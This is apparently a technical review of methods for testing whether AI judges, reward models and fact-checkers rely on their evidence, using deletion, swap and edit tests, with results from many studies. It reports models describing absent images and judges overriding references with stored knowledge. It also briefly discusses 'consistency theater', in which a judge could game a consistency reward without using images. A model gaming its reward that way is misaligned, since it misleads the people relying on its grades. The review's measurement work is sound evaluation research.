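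| Fact-checker | Initial accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.24 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.19 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.08 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.18 | 10.75 | 11.02 | 14.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with REAL | 95.66 | 99.06 | 99.99 | 99.69 |

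Standard fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by 13 points, but after four rounds of deletion the fine-tuned model still gave the correct label about 89% as often as at the start. Its training examples always contained the evidence, so training never taught it when to abstain.

REAL, the researchers' alternative, trains on each claim twice, once with the full document and the correct label, and once with the supporting sentences deleted and the label "not enough information". The resulting model was almost as accurate as one with standard fine-tuning, and it nearly always dropped its verdict after the first deletion. The change in behavior can reduce accuracy, however. On Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims that neither model had trained on, REAL scored 74.86% against 84.45% for standard fine-tuning. Because REAL trains on the same kind of deletion that the test uses, its near-perfect scores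 on that test show that it learned to abstain when sentences disappear, but not that it would adjust its verdict if a sentence's meaning changed.

Deng and colleagues conclude that models without special training rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence, but their results for some of these models suggest the opposite. Gemini and Qwen lost over 95% of their accuracy on FEVER by the fourth round. On the three other datasets, all four models without special training lost at least 92%, except Llama on Climate-FEVER, which lost 73%.

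The first round also overstates the use of stored knowledge, because a model may have left good evidence uncited. GPT-4o mini cited about 70% of the sentences that FEVER's annotators had marked as evidence, and the annotators had not marked every relevant sentence. After the first deletion, the model could often reach the same verdict from the evidence that remained. Later rounds reduce this problem, but they remove only the evidence that the model finds and cites. Accuracy also falls just as much when a model switches from "supported" to "refuted" as when it abstains. Only abstention is the right response to missing evidence, so a tester should count how often the model gives each new label.

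### When the grader imagines what is missing

A model given no image may still answer as if it had one. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that leading models wrote detailed descriptions of images they had never received, including signs of disease in medical scans. One model ranked first on a benchmark of chest X-ray questions without seeing any of the X-rays. When the researchers told models that there was no image and asked them to guess, performance fell markedly.

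Blind accuracy depends on the prompt. A judge told to "look at the image" may invent an image and grade against it, while a judge told that the image is missing may become more cautious. If the first prompt gives higher blind accuracy, it also gives a smaller accuracy gap, even though the judge uses real images the same way. A tester can run both prompts and report both gaps.

It is hard to tell from one answer whether a model has imagined an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that even an answer given with the image may not be based on it, and therefore compares a model's answers with and without the image to label likely cases. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead has judges label the answers models give when shown blank and wrong images. Compared with human labels, both judges overestimated how often models described things that were not there. A tester who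 uses a model to count invented descriptions should have people check a sample.

Models can also respond to the same replacement in opposite ways. In *Seeing without Looking*, researchers asked models to describe pictures, some of which were entirely black. Gemma 3 12B mentioned at least one absent object in 99.9% of its descriptions of the black pictures, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so in 5.1%. The researchers attribute such extremes partly to the models' habits and possibly to the scoring. All-black pictures are very different from what these models normally receive, so the responses may reveal little about how the models use ordinary photographs.

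### Refusals, ties and unreadable answers

Suppose a judge is right on 70% of pairs when it has the image. Without the image, it refuses to judge 40% of the pairs and is right on 60% of the rest. If refusals count as errors, blind accuracy is 36% and the gap is 34 points. If each refusal counts as half right, like a coin flip, blind accuracy is 56% and the gap is 14 points. If the tester drops the refusals, the gap is 10 points, but the remaining pairs may be easier than the full set. A report should give the refusal rate along with whichever accuracy it uses. The refusals show that the judge noticed the missing image, but not that it reads images correctly.

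*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) gives an extreme example of invalid answers inflating the measured effect of removing an image. Its questions are two-sided cases, so a model that gives a fixed A or B without the image scores exactly 50%, as four models did. GPT-4o instead gave answers in the wrong format, and in the condition without hints none of them were valid. Its accuracy there was 65.62 points higher with the image than without it. Valid blind answers would have scored 50%, so only about 16 of those points reflect better decisions. The rest come from the formatting failure, and requiring a valid A or B in both runs would have removed them.

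### Scores that are high by default

Some measures give a good score even when there is no evidence to check. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of finding passages for a model that answers medical questions. A judge scored each answer's faithfulness, meaning its agreement with the retrieved passages. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 when the model was given passages, and 0.978 when it was given none.

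The software lowers an answer's score when the answer contradicts the passages, and without passages there is nothing to contradict. If the measure had required the passages to support each claim, the score without passages should have been close to zero. Other measures did show the problem, including the score for how well the answer addressed the question, which fell from 0.658–0.701 to 0.287.

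The researchers also let the model write new answers without the passages, so both the evidence and the responses changed. That design measures what retrieval adds to the whole system. To test the grader, they would need to keep the original answers and remove the passages only from the grader's input. Before running such a test, they can submit a few cases with empty evidence and a plainly false response. If the response gets a high score, the measure cannot be used to test the effect of removing evidence.

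### Settings that differ between the two runs

A tester may also accidentally change more than the evidence. In *The Cost of Language*, Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) developed a method for correcting vision-language models' answers without retraining. They asked two other models to answer, with and without the image, 79 questions where the method had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the corrected answer 93.7% of the time with the image and 48.1% without it. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 81.0% and 44.3%.

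The runs with and without the image also used different thinking levels, which control how much a model reasons before answering, and different limits on output length. A model with less room to reason may do worse even with the same evidence. Paruchuri and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore does not isolate dependence on the image. The difference is large enough that the image probably accounts for much of it, but the data cannot show how much. Repeating the runs without the image at the settings used for the others would have isolated the image's effect and required 79 more calls per model.

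## Swapping in evidence from another case

A grader given a blank image or an empty document may react to the unusual input instead of to the missing information. A swap test avoids this by supplying real evidence from a different case, called the donor. Shuffling the photographs across a whole test set keeps the same photographs and responses and changes only how they are paired. This replaces p(r, e), the joint distribution of responses and evidence, with p(r)p(e), under which the two are independent.

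The correct verdict after a swap depends on the task. A fact-checker given a document about something else should decline to decide, as the judges in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* usually did. In a preference pair, an unrelated photograph often supports neither answer. If a judge that relies entirely on the photograph then has to pick an answer at random, its verdict should change about 50% of the time, not 100%.

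Some responses stay correct with almost any donor. If the tester replaces the photograph of the park bench with one of a kitchen, the answer that no name is visible is still true and the invented inscription is still false, so a judge that preferred the first answer should still prefer it. The tester has to check which answer the donor supports before counting an unchanged verdict as a fault.

### The Perceptual Score

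Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned shuffling into a measure for models that combine several kinds of input. To find out how much a model uses images, they keep each question and replace its image with one drawn at random from the test set:

perceptual score = accuracy with the original images − average accuracy with random images.

They used five random donors per case and repeated the calculation five times. To compare models, they divided the perceptual score by the model's accuracy, which gives the share of that accuracy lost in the swap. To compare tasks, they divided it by 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. LXMERT, a model for answering questions about images, scored 68.97% with the right images and 36.46% with random ones, so its perceptual score was 32.51 points. Always giving the most common answer scored 31.42%. Either division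 gives LXMERT about 47%.

The overall score can hide large differences between kinds of question. On VQA-CP, a dataset whose test answers follow different patterns from its training answers, swapping in random images lowered the accuracy of CSS, the most accurate model, from 57.89% to 36.46% overall, but only from 83.11% to 82.52% on yes/no questions. CSS trains on extra examples with altered images, questions and answers, which also changes how often each answer occurs. When Gat and colleagues gave an older model the new answer frequencies without altering any image or question, its accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, so most of CSS's advantage came from the answer frequencies.

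A low score can also point to a fault in the dataset. On SocialIQ, where a model decides whether a statement about a video is correct, replacing the video with a random one lowered the standard model's accuracy by about one point. A classifier that received only the statements beat that model, 68.65% to 64.84%, because correct statements tended to be positive in tone.

### Choosing donors

A uniform random draw sometimes returns the original case. This hardly matters with thousands of cases, but in a set of 50 it happens about once in 50 draws, and the tester should draw again when it does.

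A random draw also mixes donors for which the original answer is still correct with donors for which it is not. Suppose the question is whether a picture contains a dog, and the original picture and half of the donors do. A model that reads every picture correctly will keep its answer for that half, so the average change in its answers understates how much it uses the pictures. *SHAPE* (2022) separates donors of the same class from donors of other classes, because the two groups can push the perceptual score in opposite directions and cancel out. A tester who knows the donors' labels can report the two groups separately.

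Donors can also be more or less similar to the original. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested reward models by scoring each response under other prompts, so the prompt served as the evidence.

| Donor prompt | How they chose it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Four other prompts from the dataset | Whether the model notices a gross mismatch |
| Length-matched | Four random prompts within 10% of the original's word count | Whether prompt length explains the change |
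| Nearest | The four most similar prompts, by shared words or by a model's measure of meaning | Whether the model notices a finer mismatch |
| Related task | Three prompts that a model wrote to ask for something related but different | Whether the model uses the specific request |
| Paraphrase | Three rewordings of the original | How far wording alone moves the score |

Across seven reward models, random prompts lowered the average score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations of the model's usual scores, and related tasks lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6. Differences between paraphrases accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in scores, so new wording alone does not explain the drops.

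A donor prompt may lower the score of any response, whether or not the response fits it. To check for this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced the responses with one stock reply. The original prompt then scored higher than all four random donors about 20% of the time, which is the chance rate. When the donors were three related tasks, chance was 25%, but the original prompt scored highest 43% and 47% of the time for two of the models. For those two, part of the drop under related tasks therefore came from the prompts themselves rather than from a mismatch with the response.

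Swapping prompts in both directions separates a grader's constant preference for one prompt from the bonus it gives a response for matching its own prompt. A one-way swap combines the two effects. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute, which should not change a fair reward model's score. Responses written for the prompt with a white person scored 0.331 higher under that prompt than under the version with a black person. Responses written for the version with a black person also scored higher under the prompt with a white person, by 0.153. The average of the two figures, 0.242, is the constant preference for the prompt with a white person, and half their difference, 0.089, is the matching bonus.

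Near-duplicates like these make the most demanding test, since the grader cannot detect the swap from the topic, but they are also the hardest donors to find. For the park bench, the tester would need a photograph of a similar bench that does carry the claimed name. A compromise is to take the donor from the same request. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026), also by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, gives the judge a different clip made from the same prompt. If the judge uses the audio, its score should follow the experts' rating of the clip it was given, not their rating of the original clip.

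### Real, shuffled and grey images

Kumar and colleagues compared swapping a judge's images with removing them. They used the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B without further training, and prompted it to describe the images, list the claims in each response, check the claims against its descriptions, and only then give scores. The cases came from the image-editing and visual-reasoning parts of MMRB2, a benchmark of human preferences. The researchers ran the judge with each case's own images, with images shuffled between cases, and with a grey square in place of the images.

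The researchers also measured consistency. They switched the positions of the two responses in the input and in the judge's written notes, deleted the judge's evaluation and scores, and had it write those again. They counted the judge as consistent if it still preferred the same response in its new position. Consistency was highest with the real images, lower with the grey square and lowest with shuffled images. Accuracy fell close to chance with both the grey square and the shuffled images.

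Kumar and colleagues explain the order as follows. With a grey square, the judge invents a description, which may happen to agree with the responses. With a shuffled image, it accurately describes the wrong scene, and that description conflicts with responses written about the original image. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require reading the descriptions and counting the inventions and conflicts, not just measuring consistency and accuracy.

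The researchers also use consistency as a reward in training, but they warn that a judge could engage in "consistency theater", producing descriptions that fit together and verdicts that survive the exchange without using the images. They think this is difficult because the judge must write its descriptions before it evaluates anything, but they do not rule it out. They also note that the reward encourages use of the images only if some training cases require them.

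This judge appears to depend on images far more than the judges with image reliance scores near zero, but the tasks are different. Those judges compared written answers, which they could still read without the picture. In image editing, the responses are themselves images, and the judge must decide which edit follows the instruction, preserves the original and looks better. Replacing both edits with grey squares removes the responses as well as the evidence, so no judge can do better than chance.

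The judge's accuracy on the visual-reasoning cases had little room to fall. With the same style of prompt and real images, the judge scored 66.2% on image editing and 55.1% on reasoning. If both fell to 50%, image editing would account for about three quarters of the total loss. To test whether a judge uses the evidence in an editing task, a tester could keep both edited images and swap only the original photograph. A judge that checks whether an edit preserved the background would then compare the edit with the wrong background.

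### How much of a preference survives a change of prompt

A reward model scores each response separately and prefers the one with the higher score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from two datasets that a reward model had been trained on, and recalculated the gap between each pair's scores with random prompts from the same data in place of the original. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, so the model would often prefer the same response whatever the user had asked for.

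Ordinary training allows a grader to ignore the prompt. Each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, and training rewards the grader for widening the gap between the scores of the better and the worse response. The grader may be able to do this using features of the responses alone.

Mao and colleagues split a gap into two parts to measure how much of it is independent of the prompt. If Δ(x) is the gap under prompt x, and c is the prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, then the prompt-related part is Δ(x) − c. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a gap into the probability that the model prefers the first response, so a gap of zero gives a probability of one half.

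Once c has been subtracted, the remainder should favour neither response until someone specifies a prompt. Averaged over prompts, the preference that remains should therefore be one half:

average over x of σ(Δ(x) − c) = ½.

Raising c lowers every term, so the average falls steadily from 1 towards 0 and equals one half at exactly one value of c. A binary search finds this value by raising c when the average is above one half and lowering it when the average is below. Mao and colleagues derive the same condition from information theory. They require the prompt-related preference to carry no information about the prompt-free one. Among the splits that meet their conditions, they choose the one whose prompt-related preference has the most entropy (is least predictable overall).

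Suppose the gaps under three equally likely prompts are 3, 2 and −1. Subtracting c, which is about 1.5, leaves gaps of 1.5, 0.5 and −2.5. These correspond to preferences of about 0.82, 0.62 and 0.08, which average very nearly one half. Subtracting the plain mean of the gaps, 1.33, would instead leave an average preference of 0.53. About half of the first prompt's gap of 3 is therefore prompt-free.

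The mean can be much further off when one gap is extreme. In an example from the paper, the first response scores a million points more than the second under one prompt in a thousand, and one point less under the rest. The mean gap is about 999 in favour of the first response, although the second scores higher under 99.9% of prompts. The condition above gives a c of about −1, which correctly favours the second.

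The result also depends on which prompts the tester includes and how much weight each gets. In principle, a prompt gets more weight if it is more likely to have produced the two responses. Where Mao and colleagues cannot calculate that likelihood, they give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others. If the original prompt had all the weight, c would equal the whole original gap and the model would appear to ignore prompts completely, so a report of the prompt-free part should state the weights. The split also assumes that the two parts add up, which fails if, for example, a model's preference for length is stronger under some prompts than others.

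The gap between two responses' scores can stay the same while both scores change. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 under their own prompt and 1 and −1 under a random one. Both scores fall by 4, so the model is plainly sensitive to the mismatch, but the gap is still 2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that tests based on gaps cancel any change the two responses share. This may explain why their reward models' scores fell sharply under random prompts while the gaps in the earlier study hardly changed, though the two studies tested different models. A developer who uses a reward model to choose between two answers should look at the gap, but filtering responses to many different prompts also requires the scores.

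### Training on swapped pairs

Swapping can also supply training data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, shuffled a preference dataset twice, so that each prompt came with its own two responses and four from other prompts. They labelled the new pairs by rule, with a response that belongs to the prompt beating one that doesn't, and two responses from other prompts counting as a tie.

A well-formatted response that won under its own prompt now loses under other prompts, so formatting alone no longer predicts the label. The same applies to length. The longer response was preferred in about 60% of the original pairs, and the added pairs made the lengths of preferred and rejected responses more even.

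The procedure creates 14 new pairs for every original, most of them too easy to teach the model much. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs for reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain came from the hard chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57%, and from safety. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. The researchers suggest that superficial features matter less in mathematics and code, leaving the method less to correct.

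They also planted a shortcut by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. When they later added the phrase to candidate answers at random, the model trained on swapped pairs chose answers containing it less often than the ordinary model did.

Liu and colleagues assume that a response is still acceptable for its own prompt even if it lost its original comparison. If the response is bad, the rule teaches the model to prefer an on-topic answer, however bad, to an off-topic one.

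Mao and colleagues instead use the prompt-free part of the gap to choose training pairs. At each step they update the model on pairs where that part is small and put the others back for later. With the same base model and 300,000 training pairs, average RewardBench accuracy was 72% for ordinary training, 77% for RRM and 82% for their method.

One of their experiments suggests that examples whose correct verdict reverses are not enough by themselves. They copied pairs from a dataset, added to each copied prompt a request for the longest or shortest possible response, and reversed the label to match. Ordinary training on this mixture gave 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone. The model had learned to prefer the kind of responses that won in the copies, regardless of the prompt. Selecting pairs by their prompt-free gap brought accuracy back to 51.6%.

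Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use a separate model to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, instead of training on swapped pairs. The reconstruction error indicates how far the response has strayed from the request. Including this error in reward-model training raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%.

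Lu and colleagues' results also show that relevance is a weak indicator of quality. The reconstruction error picked out a preferred response from a restyled copy of it in 87.7% of cases, but it distinguished preferred from rejected responses only about as well as chance. It can even favor the rejected response. A refusal to answer a harmful request may look off-topic beside an answer that complies, so they switch the signal off when the preferred response looks much less relevant than the rejected one.

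### Swaps that a grader can detect from the topic

A grader may detect a random swap without reading the evidence closely. If a summary describes a court case and the swapped-in document is a recipe, a few words are enough to reveal the mismatch. The same grader might miss a wrong date in a summary of the right document. Passing a random swap test therefore shows only that the grader uses the evidence coarsely.

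Results for three reward models tested in two studies show how wide the difference can be. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how often a response scored higher under its own prompt than under all four random prompts. The accuracy figures come from *RMGAP*, whose prompts all concern the same task but each favour a different style of response.

| Reward model | Own prompt beats four random prompts (chance 20%) | Accuracy on pairs when prompts differ in the style they favour (chance 50%) |
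|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 69.97% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 67.33% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 62.68% |

The first two models almost never mistake a random prompt for the right one, yet they choose the wrong response in about a third of the pairs where the right choice depends on style. The two columns measure different decisions, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a model can score almost perfectly in the first and still make many errors in the second.

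A grader that reacts more strongly to a random swap is not necessarily better either. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of nine graders to select the best 30% of a pool of responses, the grader that penalised wrong prompts most heavily did not select the most helpful set.

Failing a random swap is more informative than passing one. If the donor evidence clearly supports a different verdict and the grader still repeats its original one, it has missed even an obvious mismatch. If the grader passes, the tester can try donor evidence on the same subject. For example, the tester can pair a summary of a company's annual report with the same company's report from the previous year. The name, the layout and most of the vocabulary will match, so the grader has to compare the figures to find that the summary doesn't match the report.

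## Changing one decisive fact in the evidence

In an edit test, the tester changes the decisive fact in a document and keeps the topic and the rest of the wording the same, so a grader has to read that fact to notice the change. The correct verdict reverses, which makes the original and the edited version a two-sided case. Testers create the second document because it is hard to find existing documents that differ only in the decisive fact, like two years of one company's annual report.

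### How to make the edit

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, had language models edit the source passages for 300 questions. One question asks how Caitlin Clark's debut affected attendance in the WNBA, the US women's basketball league, in 2024. The original passages report a 48% rise, and the edited ones report 35%.

The tester picks a fact that settles the grader's verdict, then changes it everywhere it appears. The attendance edit touched three passages, and 192 of the 300 questions needed changes to more than one passage. Statements that follow from the fact have to change too. In passages about a lawsuit over the drug Zantac, the editing model changed a verdict for the companies into one for the plaintiff. It also had to change the companies' win into a loss and their rising share prices into falling ones.

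Selvam and Ghosh put each edit through five checks, using a language model and an automatic search for traces of the original fact.

| Check | What it requires | In the attendance example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The new value is the same kind of thing as the old one | Both are percentages |
| Effect on the answer | A faithful answer would change | The answer becomes 35% |
| Consistency | Every edited passage supports the new fact | No passage still supports 48% |
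| No leaks | The old value and any distinctive clues to it are gone | "48%" no longer appears |
| Contradiction | The original passages support the old fact and contradict the new one | They report 48%, which rules out 35% |

Of the 300 edits, 275 passed all five. One that failed replaced "two" with "seventeen" as the number of Ethereum's 19 upgrades that had moved the cryptocurrency's price. The question was about benefits and risks for long-term investors, and its answer barely depends on that number.

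Even if a text search finds no other mention of the original fact, a grader may be able to calculate it from other numbers in the evidence. The edited attendance passage still gives the season's total of 2,353,735. If another passage gave the previous season's total, about 1.59 million, a grader could work out that the real rise was 48%. A tester should therefore check for such numbers too.

Replacing names automatically takes less work but produces stranger text. For *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) made 99,094 edited passages by finding the name, date or number that answers a question and substituting another of the same type. In a passage about the actor David Soul, "Chicago" became "Amritsar", so the passage says he was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". In another example, Sri Lanka should have replaced the Maldives as the answer, but the printed passage still names the Maldives.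 The program also leaves pronouns and abbreviations unchanged.

All 200 passages in a random audit nevertheless passed four automatic checks for the presence of the new name, the absence of the old one, a change in the text, and the text's length. The audit sampled only one of the two source datasets, and both of these examples come from the other. The checks would not have caught "Amritsar, Illinois" even if the audit had included it. If a grader disregards such a passage, it may be because the passage makes no sense.

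Before running the grader, the tester should write down the correct verdict for each response under each version of the evidence. An answer that reports a 48% rise should go from accepted to rejected, and one that reports 35% should go from rejected to accepted. An answer that says only that attendance rose should stay accepted, which makes it a control for graders that react to any change. Recording the direction of each expected change also lets the tester detect a grader like Khanbayov and Kurban's always-opposite judge.

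These predictions hold only if the response has no other errors. Selvam and Ghosh had a person review 25 cases in which a judge reported an error even though the answer avoided the planted falsehood. In 22, the judge had found a different, real error, and none of the 25 was a clear false alarm. One answer, for example, credited an accounting rule to the wrong regulator. A tester who expected acceptance would have counted those 22 correct rejections as mistakes.

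### Judges given a different reference answer

A reference answer is the easiest evidence to edit because it is often a single name or number. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the references for about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and about 450 from a fourth, and tested 13 judges.

For a question about who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. In a random swap, the new reference is an answer of the same type taken from another question, here Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 writes a believable wrong answer, here the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept a plausible reference only if none of the 13 judges marked it correct. Because the reference is the judge's only evidence, either swap reverses the correct verdict, as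 editing a decisive fact would.

Each question also has one answer that agrees with the original reference and one that agrees with the new one. Pairing each reference with each answer gives four cases. The judge should accept the answer if it matches the given reference and reject it otherwise, regardless of what is true about the World Cup. People checked the references, the answers and the resulting labels.

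Lee and colleagues then define a gap:

reference-polarity accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with new references.

Each accuracy is the average over two of the four cases. A judge that follows the reference should have an accuracy gap of zero here, whereas in a removal test a large gap suggests that the grader uses its evidence.

Simple rules provide baselines for interpreting the scores. Given the new reference, a judge that uses only its knowledge that the original answer is true accepts that answer and rejects the matching one, so it is wrong both times and scores 0%. A judge that rejects everything is right about the original answer and wrong about the matching one, so it scores 50%. The table adds two rules that combine the reference with stored knowledge. Figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

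| Rule for accepting an answer | Accuracy, original reference | New reference, original answer | New reference, matching answer | Accuracy, new reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It matches the reference | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| It matches stored knowledge | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Never accept | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| It matches both | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| It matches either | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

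A judge that never accepts any answer has a gap of zero, so a gap of zero does not by itself show that a judge follows the reference. An accuracy of 50% with new references could come from any of three rules, and distinguishing them requires separate results for the two answers.

The differences between judges were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, new reference | New reference, original answer | New reference, matching answer |
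|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.5 | 57.2 | 96.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.0 | 45.7 | 68.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 23.1 | 47.1 |
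| Qwen3 4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 91.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 24.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 74.6 | 94.4 |

Every judge scored above 92% with the original references, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. With the new references, GPT-4o's score fell by 48.7 points and GPT-5's by only 2.3. Larger models were not consistently better, and Qwen2.5 72B, for example, did worse than the 7B version.

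The falls were smaller on the other datasets and with plausible references. GPT-4o lost 27 to 37 points on the other three datasets with random swaps, and 8 to 22 points across all four with plausible ones. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, which shows that a judge can largely avoid this weakness, although Lee and colleagues describe it as a fundamental limitation of current judges.

### Not reading the reference, or reading and overriding it

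A judge might fail this test because it doesn't process the reference, or because it does but still bases its verdict on prior knowledge. In the first case, it gives an answer the same verdict whichever reference it receives, apart from noise.

GPT-4o's grades depend on the reference. On SciQ, it accepted the original answer at least 96% of the time when the reference agreed, but only 14.5% of the time when the reference alone was swapped for a random one that disagreed. However, it also rejected 86% of the answers that matched the new reference. This is close to accepting an answer only when it matches both the reference and the model's stored knowledge. No answer can match both after a random swap, so GPT-4o rejects nearly everything and scores about 50%.

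Testing only the answers that match the new reference would have wrongly suggested that GPT-4o ignored the change. It rejected nearly all of these answers under the original reference and still rejected most of them under the new one. Only its verdicts on the original answers show the reference's influence.

Other judges fail differently. The 4B thinking version of Qwen3 accepted 92.7% of the matching answers but also 76% of the original ones, much like a judge that accepts any answer supported by either the reference or its stored knowledge. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 77% of the original answers and 47% of the matching ones, which is closer to how a judge would behave if it relied on stored knowledge alone. GPT-4o and the Qwen3 model have similar accuracies with new references, 49.8% and 58.3%, but GPT-4o would reject good answers and the Qwen3 model would pass bad ones.

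Lee and colleagues ran a control to test whether judges can grade against a changed reference at all. They asked each judge the question directly and, where its answer differed from the original reference, used that answer as the new reference. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, the gap almost disappeared. The judges could follow a replacement reference when it matched their own answer, so a failure to understand the instructions is unlikely to explain the large gaps.

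The control does not show that judges override every reference they disagree with. In these cases the original reference, not the new one, conflicts with the judge's own answer. A judge that always preferred its own belief would therefore have done badly with the original references and well with the new ones, but the two accuracies were nearly equal. The judges probably held these beliefs only weakly. For example, when a question asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o's own answer, "secularism", conflicted only slightly with the reference, "separationism".

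A stricter control would use only beliefs that the judge holds firmly. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) counts an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives it for several rewordings of the question and also rejects the alternative. Lee and colleagues also tested FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers go out of date, and found a smaller gap for fast-changing facts than for permanent ones. This fits the idea that firm knowledge is harder to displace.

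How absurd the new reference looks also affects whether the grader follows it. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of matching answers when the new reference was plausible, compared with 14.0% when it was random. Both kinds of reference are false, so conflict with stored knowledge cannot by itself explain the difference. GPT-4o may have rejected some answers after random swaps because they did not fit the question.

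Changing the prompt helped only partly. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it should grade by the reference alone. On SciQ, this cut the gap from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random swaps, and from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Asking it to reason step by step before the verdict cut the gap for plausible swaps to 17.8 but raised the gap for random swaps to 66.2. A gap of 66.2 points means accuracy under the new references was at most 33.8%, lower than a judge would get by rejecting every answer. GPT-4o must therefore have accepted at least 32% of the original answers, up from 14.5%, which is closer to grading from stored knowledge alone.

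The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge explicitly put its own knowledge above the reference. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the new reference is the actor Bing Russell. The judge noted that the right answer was Shere Khan and that the submitted answer repeated the reference's error, then marked the submitted answer incorrect.

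A tester who can see a model's probabilities can also use them to detect evidence that the model read but overrode. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, ran question-answering models, not graders, with and without an edited passage and compared the next-word probabilities at each word. The passage may make the answer it supports much more likely without making it the most likely. The model's probabilities then change even though its answer stays the same.

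Yu and colleagues then exaggerated the difference. If z₁ is the model's raw score for a word with the passage and z₀ its score without it, their method uses

(1 + α)z₁ − αz₀,

where α is larger at words where the passage and stored knowledge seem to conflict. For Llama 3 8B on one set of edited passages, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 70.2% to 88.2%, without any retraining. If the passage had no influence on the scores, z₁ and z₀ would be equal and the method would change nothing. In many of the original failures, then, the passage had influenced the model but not enough to decide the answer.

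The same comparison would work for a judge that exposes its probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect". If a new reference raises the probability of accepting a matching answer from 2% to 35%, the judge still rejects the answer, but it has plainly used the reference. For a judge that returns only a verdict, the tester can run all four pairings of reference and answer, and separately ask the judge to state what the reference says. If the judge states this correctly but still grades against the reference, it has overridden the reference.

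Whether a judge is wrong to override the reference depends on the task. Overriding can correct a mistaken reference, but if the reference records something that changed after the judge's training, or a fact from a fictional setting, a judge that overrides it will mark correct answers wrong.

### Edited passages

Judges can also override longer evidence. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge of answers drawn from passages that conflicted with models' beliefs. One question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The passage, written to be implausible, recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The response said that home treatment was possible and repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o wrote that the response agreed with the reference about home treatment but marked it incorrect because the advice was false and dangerous.

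Across 50 examples, Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human annotators and 0.90 between the humans. The researchers found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge in some of the disagreements, but the sample is too small to estimate how often.

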